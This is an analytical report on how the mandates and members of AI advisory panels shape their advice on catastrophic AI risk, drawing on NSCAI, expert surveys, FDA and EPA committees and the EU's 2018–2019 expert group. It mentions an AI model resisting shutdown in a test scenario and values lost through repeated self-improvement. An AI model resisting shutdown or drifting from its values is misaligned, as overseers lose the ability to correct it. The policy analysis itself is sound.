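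NSCAI's final report fits its mandate well. It devotes a chapter with five recommendations to military escalation, which Congress had named. The contents page, *The Final Report*, lists 8 of the 16 chapters under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition".

The commission may also have deferred to the Defense Department. Chapter 4 of its report concludes that the department's existing procedures can ensure that autonomous weapons are safe and reliable, whereas chapter 7 calls for "an entirely new type" of testing because traditional methods give too little assurance. The commissioners may have thought that the procedures were sound and only the tests were outdated. Still, the first conclusion suited the department, which had helped to set up the commission.

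The commission's treatment of pandemics fits less neatly. GCRI and its partners noted that its first two reports, both from 2019, did not cover preparing for them. After COVID-19 broke out, the commission published a series of papers on pandemics, and its executive director wrote that it took "no leap of imagination" to envisage an engineered pathogen that would be even worse. The commission's members and the list of subjects in the law had not changed. A disaster had put pandemics on the agenda, much as Wiener's theory of neglected catastrophes would predict.

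### Separating the mandate from the members

The main objection to this position is that sponsors choose the mandate and the members together. In Norway, the responsible ministry prepares both and the Cabinet approves them. In the American case, Congress wrote the law and its committee leaders chose commissioners. A legislature that wants to win a technology race will probably ask a commission how to win it and appoint people who care about winning. *Party representation on commissions* (Forum and Hesstvedt, 2026) suggests that choosing members may itself be a key way for governments to control what commissions produce.

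This makes the effects hard to separate. Suppose, for example, that researchers could observe many panels of four kinds and record how many recommended action on loss of control.

| | Mostly independent experts | Mostly stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to examine severe risks | 70% | 60% |
| Mandate to promote AI | 20% | 10% |

Suppose changing an advisory body's mandate makes a difference of 50 percentage points, and changing its members makes a difference of 10. If cautious governments always appoint experts to examine risks, and ambitious ones always appoint stakeholders to promote AI, researchers will see only 70% for the first group and 10% for the second. They won't be able to tell how much of the 60-point gap comes from each change, so critics of stakeholder panels could attribute all of it to the members.

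The effects of mandate and membership may also depend on each other. If a mandate forbids any discussion of loss of control, experts and stakeholders will both omit it, and membership will seem not to matter. If the mandate merely allows the subject, as NSCAI's did, members and staff decide whether to discuss it. A comparison limited to panels with narrow mandates would therefore underestimate the effect of membership.

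To separate the effects of membership, mandate, staff and agenda, researchers need cases where only one of them changes. A government might replace only the members, for example, or move the secretariat out of the ministry and keep the members. Norway's records offer a partial substitute, since researchers could compare commissions under the same ministry that had similar members but different numbers of ministry secretaries. They would have to measure how closely each report followed the ministry's earlier position, which Hesstvedt and Christensen did not do.

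An experiment would give a clearer answer about drafting. Two teams of staff could receive the same evidence, with one told to write about opportunities and the other about severe risks. Researchers would then randomly assign each draft to several panels of experts and several of stakeholders, and grade the texts the panels adopted. If those texts differed mainly according to the starting draft, the staff would have mattered more than the members.

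Comparing successive drafts of real reports is easier but reveals less. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) already had chapters on autonomous weapons and justified confidence under their final titles. Comparing it with the March version could show what the commissioners softened or cut in the last two months, but not which subjects the staff had left out before drafting began. To learn that, researchers would need the early agendas, including the April 2019 agenda that the commission withheld, and the lists of rejected topics and witnesses.

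## Do members' backgrounds predict the advice?

Outsiders rarely see a committee's early agendas, but they can usually find out who sat on it. If members' backgrounds predicted the advice, a minister could tell roughly from the membership list how the committee would treat a severe risk. This would require members' careers to predict their beliefs, and the text the committee adopts to reflect those beliefs.

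Surveys of AI experts provide evidence about what those experts believe. The best evidence about the advice that advisory bodies adopt comes from American committees on drugs, air pollution and vaccines, where researchers can count votes or compare two groups that had the same job.

### What AI experts believe

Famous AI researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which many people in the field call p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their guesses, which include 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, so a minister could not have told from their CVs alone which of them was worried.

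These guesses are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for producing them, and that "doom" may mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation.

Larger surveys are slightly more informative. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of published AI researchers. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, so the median answer was 10% or lower. Those answers are now mainly of historical interest, because experts' views have shifted quickly as the models have improved.

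Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI to find the reasons behind the disagreement. Respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
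|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people from industry gave similar answers. They differed by 0.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Field reports only percentages for each profession, but these are consistent with 57 academics, 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. People from industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

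This is some evidence against the idea that working for a company makes people dismiss severe risks. However, the industry respondents were engineers and researchers who answered anonymously. A policy director who has to defend an employer's position in a committee might answer differently, whatever they privately believe.

Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.7 points on the same statement. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people, but it has more than one possible explanation. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded the survey, and people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to go into safety research. Still, a government would probably get much the same range of opinion if it replaced its panel's industry engineers with machine learning professors, but a different range if it added several safety researchers.

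Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The belief that catastrophic risks are overstated had a correlation of −0.23 with familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

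Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, but could not show that any of them had a significant effect on participants' views. An extract that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, but the result gives no reason to expect much from a briefing paper. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning, so a panel made up only of safety researchers would have its own gaps in knowledge.

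The survey's biggest weakness is that about nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. If all the non-respondents disagreed, the share agreeing among everyone invited would be about 4%, and if they all agreed, it would be about 94%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey cannot show where the actual share falls between them.

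Answers also depend on how a question is worded. While 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A panel could truthfully cite this survey as evidence that most experts take catastrophic risks seriously, or that a large share think those risks are exaggerated.

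A single survey also cannot show how people respond to new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who adjust their forecasts most appropriately. A government could use such a record to choose panel members for their judgement, which job titles do not reveal.

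### Turning 20 opinions into one number

Even if a government knew what every member believed, it could not predict the panel's published estimate without knowing how the panel would combine their views. Suppose six of a panel's 20 members privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years at 10%, and the other fourteen put it at 0.1%. The panel would publish about 3% if it used the mean and 0.1% if it used the median.

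The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is 0.1%. The mean is (6 × 10% + 14 × 0.1%) ÷ 20 = 3.07%, about thirty times as high. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates' orders of magnitude, is 0.4%. If the panel's threshold for listing a risk is a likelihood above 1%, it will include the catastrophe only if it uses the mean.

Now suppose the government replaces some of the unworried members with worried ones.

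| Members who say 10% | Members who say 0.1% | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 11 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| 11 | 9 | 10% | 1.3% | 5.5% |

Replacing three members doesn't change the median, but replacing two more multiplies it by a hundred. The mean rises by about half a percentage point with each replacement. Someone who studied only published medians could therefore conclude that membership made no difference or an enormous one, depending on how close the panel was to an even split.

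There is a good argument for using the mean. Expected harm is proportional to probability, so a minister who thinks each of the 20 members is equally likely to be right should use the mean of their estimates. For a catastrophe that would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, the mean gives an expected harm of about 30,700 units, and the median gives 1,000.

One extreme member cannot move the median much, which is the argument for using it. If one of the fourteen changed their estimate to 100%, the mean would rise from about 3% to 8%. With the mean, a sponsor who wanted an alarming number would need to appoint only one or two such people.

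A panel can avoid choosing between averages by publishing the spread of its members' estimates. It could tell a minister in one sentence that six of its 20 members put the chance at 10% and the rest at 0.1%, a split that none of the averages shows.

Some forecasters use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 such studies on AI from 2014 to 2024. Anonymity would suit a panel with many stakeholders, because a company's employee could give an honest estimate without publicly contradicting the company. But the method is designed to produce consensus, so the six worried members might move towards the majority's view without learning anything new.

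### Financial ties and votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists for advice on particular drugs. Members disclose their financial ties, and transcripts record how they vote, so researchers can check whether members with ties vote differently.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest. At the 76 meetings with analysable yes-or-no votes on a specific drug, people with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Without their votes, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but no majority would have changed sides.

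Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. This does not look like simple self-interest, since such votes were presumably bad for the competitor. The result for ties to the drug's own maker was too uncertain to interpret, because it came from only 11 meetings. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie may signal sympathy with the industry as a whole.

The FDA thought the same figures showed members voting against their financial interests, and paid for a larger study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added meetings up to early 2008 and committees on medical devices and biological products. It found no evidence that having a financial interest made members more likely to vote in its favour.

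Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed a still larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, and did find such an effect, but only for some ties. The last column of the table gives the results as percentages, assuming that a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor (the company whose drug is under review).

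| Member's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to a member without ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (*p* = 0.48) | 54% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 (*p* = 0.03) | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (*p* = 0.005) | 83% |

Sitting on the sponsor's advisory board may not have caused those votes, since companies may invite specialists who already like their drugs. The cause matters less to someone choosing a committee, because board membership predicts the vote either way.

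The size of these effects also helps explain why ties so rarely changed a result. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), the median share of members with a conflict was about 13%, or one or two people on a committee of 12. If a tie raises each one's chance of voting yes by 10 percentage points, they add about 0.15 yes votes on average. But a stakeholder-heavy panel of 12 has at least six members with a stake. If they behaved like members of a company's advisory board, they would add about two yes votes, enough to decide a close question. A developer's employee also has more to lose than a professor who advises a drug company a few days a year.

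When ties to drug makers are common, they can change a committee's advice, as they did at one FDA meeting outside Lurie's study. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers from the same class. People who had received consulting fees from one or more of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the others. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

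Excluding people with ties can reduce a committee's expertise, though. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist took part in a meeting about a diabetes drug's effects on the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, examined a law that effectively excluded members with ties. Average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up, which nobody had intended. They also found that members' expertise predicted votes better than their ties did. An AI panel that excluded everyone from the developers might likewise have no member who had worked with an unreleased model and could question a company's account of one.

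Members who speak for the public can also have industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11%, the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Nobody yet knows whether these ties affected the votes. They suggest that counting the industry and civil society seats on an AI panel could be misleading, because a digital rights charity may depend on grants from a technology company.

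### Why backgrounds may matter more for AI

AI panels usually write reports rather than vote on whether a product may be sold. A member with a conflict of interest can get a sentence in a report softened without leaving a record that researchers could count. The drug studies therefore cannot show how strongly such conflicts affect AI reports, even if the members of both kinds of panel are equally honest.

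A drug committee also has clinical trials, which limit how far its members can reasonably disagree. On the imaginary panel of 20, a member of the worried camp puts the chance that the danger is real at 10%, and a member of the other camp puts it at 0.1%. If both then see a result that is 10,000 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, each should multiply their odds by 10,000 under Bayes' rule. The worried member moves to 99.9% and the unworried one to 91%, so they largely agree.

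Suppose instead that the result is only three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A test in which a model resists shutdown in an artificial scenario might be evidence of about that strength. The worried member's estimate rises to 25% and the unworried member's to 0.3%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same test, but the first estimate is still more than eighty times the second.

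When evidence is weak, people stay close to their initial views, which depend on their training and previous work. Members' backgrounds should therefore affect advice about loss of control, where the evidence is weaker, more than advice about drugs. Nobody has tested this prediction on a real AI panel.

### The dismissed air-pollution panel

In 2018 the EPA accidentally created a comparison between two groups of advisers. The agency was reviewing its limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people inhale. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee officially advises on those limits, and a larger panel of specialists on particles and health was helping the committee.

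On 10 October the EPA disbanded the specialist panel. Officials gave no reason, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Dissolves Advisory Panel of Scientists*. Acting administrator Andrew Wheeler handed the review to the seven-member committee and announced new committee members, as the Environmental Protection Network's *Summary of PM Letter* (2018) explains.

That December, 15 of the dismissed scientists, including two former chairs of the official committee, sent its new chair 8 findings and 44 recommendations without being invited to. The Environmental Protection Network's *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019) lists the findings, including that the EPA's draft summary of the science needed numerous corrections. But the scientists also defended the agency's method for deciding whether pollution causes a disease, calling it well vetted, so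 they were not simply attacking the agency that had dismissed them.

Exactly a year after their dismissal, they met as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel, chaired by H. Christopher Frey of North Carolina State University. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting. On 22 October 2019 they published their advice to the EPA. Their main conclusion was that the existing limits did not protect public health (Goldman, 2019, *The Experts Have Spoken*).

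The official committee met the same week. According to Goldman's article, reprinted by Common Dreams (2019), the committee had already acknowledged that it lacked the expertise for the review. Most of its members nevertheless advised keeping the annual limit on fine particles, and the EPA kept it in 2020.

Two groups considered the same question and the same body of research, and came to opposite conclusions. This is better evidence that membership matters than any of the drug studies, because it concerns the advice itself and not just individual votes. But the groups differed in more than their members, since EPA staff supported one and an advocacy group hosted the other.

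The independent panel's members had also volunteered. Scientists who were content with the existing limits had less reason to give up their time, and their absence alone could have made the panel more critical. That effect was probably small, since the Union of Concerned Scientists puts the panel's membership at 20 both before and after the dismissal. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Gillings School faculty member joins other experts in independent review* (2019) reports that the original panel had 26 members, in which case about six did not return.

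The case is less relevant to the dispute over stakeholders than it first appears, because both groups consisted mainly of people with scientific or technical training. The clearest difference was that one group had about three times as many specialists, who covered more of the subject. For AI panels, this suggests asking whether any member knows the relevant research before asking who employs the members.

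AI researchers could copy this method if a government's panel ignored loss of control. A group of outside specialists could write its own report under the same terms of reference, and readers could compare the two. The air-pollution scientists could read the same published studies as the official committee, but outside AI specialists would not see any confidential tests that a developer shared with the government's panel. A difference between the reports might therefore come from the evidence instead of the members.

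### The replaced vaccine committee

In June 2025, Kennedy, the US health secretary, replaced every member of the vaccine advisory committee. The committee's task stayed the same, so this is the closest thing to an experiment on how membership affects advice.

The advice changed within months. In September 2025 the new members recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). Raymond reports that the committee also voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines generally. New research is unlikely to explain so many changes in so short a time.

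All of those votes remain suspended under Judge Murphy's March 2026 ruling, which also suspended 13 appointments and a January government memo that had cut the childhood vaccination schedule, according to BioWorld. The administration appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

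By the October appeal hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. It still could not meet when Rochelle Walensky, a professor of medicine at Harvard, described its situation at a conference that autumn. IDSA Reporter, which covered the talk in November in *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), belongs to a medical society that is one of the plaintiffs. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

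The episode shows that new members can reverse a committee's advice while its task stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the effect of members' backgrounds. The replacements had less experience with vaccines than members of a scientific committee normally would, but Kennedy, an opponent of existing vaccine policy, had also chosen them. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from missing expertise and how much from opinions they already held. Experienced vaccine scientists with the same opinions might have voted similarly.

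New policy also came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency the committee advises, which issued the January memo. Future comparisons will be harder to interpret because a new charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. The next members will have different instructions as well as different backgrounds.

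A government could choose an AI panel for its opinions far more easily. Murphy could object that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. But on loss of control, a government could fill a panel with highly qualified researchers who share LeCun's view if it wanted reassurance, or Hinton's if it wanted alarm. A court that checked only credentials would find nothing wrong with either panel.

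## The EU expert group of 2018 and 2019

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, and its members soon disagreed about whether their work should cover dangerous future AI. The group had to write two documents for the Commission, one on ethics guidelines and one with recommendations on policy and investment. The draft guidelines of December 2018 include a section on AI that might lose its alignment with human values. That section is much shorter in the final guidelines of April 2019, and its examples appear only in a footnote. Several members complained that industry had weakened the guidelines, but the two opponents of this section whom journalists named were academics.

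### A mixed group of about 50

The Commission deliberately chose a mixed group. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) explains that the Commission included companies because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, which were voluntary. The academics came from fields including philosophy, law and computer science, and the civil society members came from consumer organisations, campaign groups and trade unions. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission, so this is an insider's account.

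Published counts of the members differ. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, gave one count in slides from March 2019, hosted by the European Parliament. *No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta published in English by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, counts lobbying associations together with companies. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a larger total. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, gave the final membership.

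| Count | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides, European Parliament | 23 | 19 | 10 | Not listed | 52 |
| Klöver and Fanta | 26 | Not listed | 10 | Not listed | 52 |
| EUobserver | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 |
| Breton, final membership | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 50 |

The Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, so the total of 56 may include people who never served together. The 10 civil society members in the slides probably include public bodies, since 10 is the combined total for the two groups in Breton's answer.

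Business and civil society together held 57% of the seats in EUobserver's count (32 of 56) and 58% in Breton's (29 of 50), so the group was stakeholder-heavy by either count, although business alone never had more than half the seats. Breton explained the number of companies by saying that the Commission needed different types and sizes from different sectors. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up.

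Some of the academics also sat as representatives of organizations. Metzinger represented the 850 universities of the European University Association, according to the author note in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* by Metzinger and Coeckelbergh. The group's best-known critic of industry was therefore a stakeholder member under the official labels.

### Nine months and a consensus rule

The group had six months from its first meeting to produce a draft and another three to revise it, while also preparing its second report. Smuha lists nine in-person meetings, totalling 13 days, before the members adopted the guidelines. If each day allowed seven hours of discussion, the 52 members would have had an average of an hour and three quarters each to speak on every subject, from facial recognition to the meaning of "bias". Members and others criticised the timetable. The members had wanted to test their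 checklist for companies on a few real uses of AI before publishing it, but had to drop the plan.

Under its rules, the group adopted documents by consensus and voted only if consensus failed. A member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. The members agreed to the document as a whole but, according to a note on its first page, did not all agree with every statement in it. This was a looser requirement than the strict rule under which a group of 52 would almost never keep a contested passage.

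Smuha rightly argues that consensus prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. But a consensus rule also makes it easier for a group to block other people's proposals, which was the complaint against industry.

### Self-improving AI in the December draft

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a chapter on five "critical concerns". Four are about uses of AI that already existed or were in development: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, governments scoring their citizens, and autonomous weapons. Section 5.5 covers the fifth, "potential longer-term concerns", and gives three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision.

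A footnote explains the danger in the third example. A general AI might build a more powerful successor, which builds another, and so on. Even if the first designers had carefully given the system human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived. Suppose, for illustration, that each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving them. The chance that they survive 50 redesigns is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

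The group wrote that the probability of such scenarios "may from today's perspective be very low" but that the harm could in some instances be very high. It concluded that they deserved attention and called for investment in reducing the uncertainty about them.

The group also wanted to prepare for "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that scientific methods cannot compute their probability. This fits badly with the rest, because if nobody can compute the probability, "very low" is only an impression. That impression could still be sound, but it is a weak reason for giving the subject less attention.

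In a note at the top of section 5.5, the members described the section as "highly controversial" among themselves and asked the public for its views. The whole chapter has a similar but milder note, so they also disagreed about other topics, though less sharply than about general AI.

The draft earns the top grade on the recognition scale for loss of control, "made the subject of a recommendation". It also explains how the harm could come about and weighs likelihood against severity, which the grade does not require. The recommendation was modest. The group asked for more research and, in the footnote, for safety conditions on work on self-improving AI, but not for tests or limits that a regulator could enforce.

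### What was left in April

The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Comments contradicted one another on some subjects, and Smuha calls general AI the most blatant example. Some commenters wanted the guidelines to cover it and others wanted it left out, and the group's members were similarly divided.

The final guidelines kept a short passage on long-term concerns, in which the group advised keeping them in view and assessing them regularly. The group moved its examples to footnote 76, where it noted that some consider general AI, artificial consciousness and similar developments to be long-term concerns, while many others consider them unrealistic.

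| | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of general AI | Main text, with a footnote explaining the danger | Footnote 76 only |
| How the harm could happen | Values lost through repeated self-improvement | No explanation |
| Likelihood | Possibly "very low" from today's perspective | "Unrealistic" in the view of many |
| Request | Investment in research to reduce uncertainty | Regular assessment of long-term concerns |
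| Grade for loss of control | Made the subject of a recommendation | Mentioned |

"Mentioned" better describes how the final text of April treats loss of control, though the grade is debatable. The request for regular assessment concerns long-term risks in general, so a government could follow it, side with the "many others" in the footnote, and never look at general AI. But regular assessment is an action someone can take, and a generous reader could give the text the top grade as well.

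The change from "very low" to "unrealistic" matters more than the lost paragraphs, because a very unlikely event can still rank high on a list of risks if the harm is large enough, while an unrealistic one does not belong on the list.

Klöver and Fanta wrongly reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely"; their own article quotes the footnote that survived. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also exaggerated when he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". He was more accurate in another line from the piece, quoted by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, which says that the real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Haggstrom had helped Metzinger draft some text near the end of the process, but none of it made the final version.

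### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger's better-known complaint is about the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing them up. They held workshops and produced a list that included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

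According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. He told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed in. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She said that industry members had wanted to play down AI's risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group DigitalEurope, had made sure "red lines" was removed.

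Industry very likely pushed for the deletion, since two members from different organisations said so on the record. Metzinger is the only source for the threat to leave.

DigitalEurope has not answered the charge directly. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver three years later. Her only statement on the process came on the day of publication, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She praised "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group", said its members had worked hard to find consensus, and argued that companies and governments using AI need concrete, pragmatic guidance.

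There is a respectable case against red lines. The Commission had picked the group's fifty members to write voluntary guidelines, and parliaments normally decide whether to ban a technology permanently. In his own slides, Metzinger calls for binding rules with full democratic legitimacy, which no list of red lines from this group could have had.

He also overstated the result when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. As Smuha points out, the final guidelines describe some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. They add that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development or use of a system "should not proceed in that form". The group did drop a list of specific uses that would always have been ruled out. A company that wants to sell facial recognition would find the general principle much easier to accept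 than the list.

If industry did threaten to walk out, the threat would have worked under any voting rules, because the Commission wanted companies to adopt the guidelines voluntarily. The other members could have outvoted Google, SAP and Airbus, but the companies most likely to use the guidelines would then have publicly rejected them.

This is the best evidence in this case for the critics of stakeholder panels. It supports the narrower version of their argument, that members with something to lose resist firm recommendations more than they resist discussing risk. But most of the red lines concerned present or near-term uses of AI, whose harms broad panels are supposed to be good at noticing. The group did notice these harms and kept them in the final text as "concerns".

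The red lines partly overlapped with the long-term risks. Hegemann (2019), in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, an article for the German news site ZEIT ONLINE, reports that the list also ruled out creating artificial consciousness and letting systems make ethical decisions without human control. Removing the list therefore also removed the strictest proposals on two of the three long-term examples. Neither Hegemann nor the other journalists mention self-improving AI among the red lines they describe.

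### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger called the whole exercise "ethics washing", which he defines in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to Times Higher Education, he made the same charge about academic research, telling university leaders that technology firms pay for work on AI ethics to give an impression of action.

Smuha replies that the Commission, not the group, decided to make the guidelines voluntary, and that the members stated in the text that the guidelines were no substitute for legislation. The group's second report, in June 2019, also asked the EU to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The companies on the group put their names to this report, which would be odd if they had joined to prevent regulation.

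Later events also count against the strong version of the charge. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a binding AI law, which EUobserver says drew on five of the group's seven main requirements. The weaker claim that the ethical debate delayed legislation is harder to dismiss. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. It is impossible to know whether the law would otherwise have come sooner.

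None of this much harmed the guidelines' reputation, even with Metzinger, who called them a compromise he was not proud of but also the best document in the world on the subject.

### Who opposed the passage on general AI

Klöver and Fanta report that the dispute over long-term risk involved different people. They say that Virginia Dignum, who works on the ethics of AI, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. The article quotes neither of them and does not name its source for the threat. EUobserver later quoted Floridi at some length, but not about the threat. This is therefore a single unconfirmed report, though it is more believable than most such reports because it does not fit the article's theme, the power of industry.

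Smuha's testimony supports this. She writes that the risks of general AI and artificial moral agents caused more discussion than any other subject, and that the members debated them until the last hour of their last meeting before adoption, in March 2019. The members widely accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether these particular developments counted as risks. She writes that the dividing lines on the most controversial points, of which general AI is her first example, "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups".

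She was in a good position to know, and she wrote within months of the events. She also had reasons to see it that way, because she had coordinated the process for the Commission, which was being criticized for appointing too many companies, and a dispute that cut across the stakeholder groups makes the appointments look better. She gives no names or numbers, and since she says only "often", some disputes may have followed stakeholder lines. An anonymous tally of members' positions would settle the matter, but neither she nor the Commission has published one.

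Her claim still deserves a good deal of weight, because much of the evidence for it comes from critics of the process. Klöver and Fanta name only academics as opponents of the passage, and its main defender was also an academic. The two sides' official capacities were even the reverse of what critics of stakeholder panels would expect. Metzinger, who wanted the warning, represented an organisation, whereas EUobserver discusses Floridi in connection with the rules for experts appointed in a personal capacity.

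Smuha's claim does not rebut Metzinger and Pachl, because her examples are general AI and a principle that AI should "do good", and she does not mention the red lines. Industry could have forced out the red lines while academics fought one another over general AI. The evidence fits that combination better than it fits either account alone.

A critic might argue that industry influenced the group through its academics. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and in 2019 he joined an advisory council that Google announced and then cancelled within about a week. Floridi replied that he does all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto told EUobserver that funding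 can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because academics who dislike the companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund.

That may explain why a panel's academics are friendlier to industry than academics in general, but it does not explain this dispute very well. EUobserver does not connect anyone's funding with the passage on general AI, and many researchers in 2019 doubted, for reasons unrelated to funding, that such systems were possible. It is also unclear what a technology company would have gained by removing a call for more research.

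### Why the supporters did not hold out

The group included people who worried about extreme risks. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre that studies such risks, was one of the 52 members. He and Metzinger could both have refused to sign and attached a dissenting opinion explaining why self-improving AI belonged in the text, but they signed, as did everyone else. All the reported threats to leave came from members who wanted something removed from the text.

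A veto is harder to use for keeping a passage than for cutting one. Supporters of the warning would have damaged a document they mostly approved of if they had refused to sign it over one section. The final deadline was days away, and a footnote recording both opinions was an easy way to settle the dispute.

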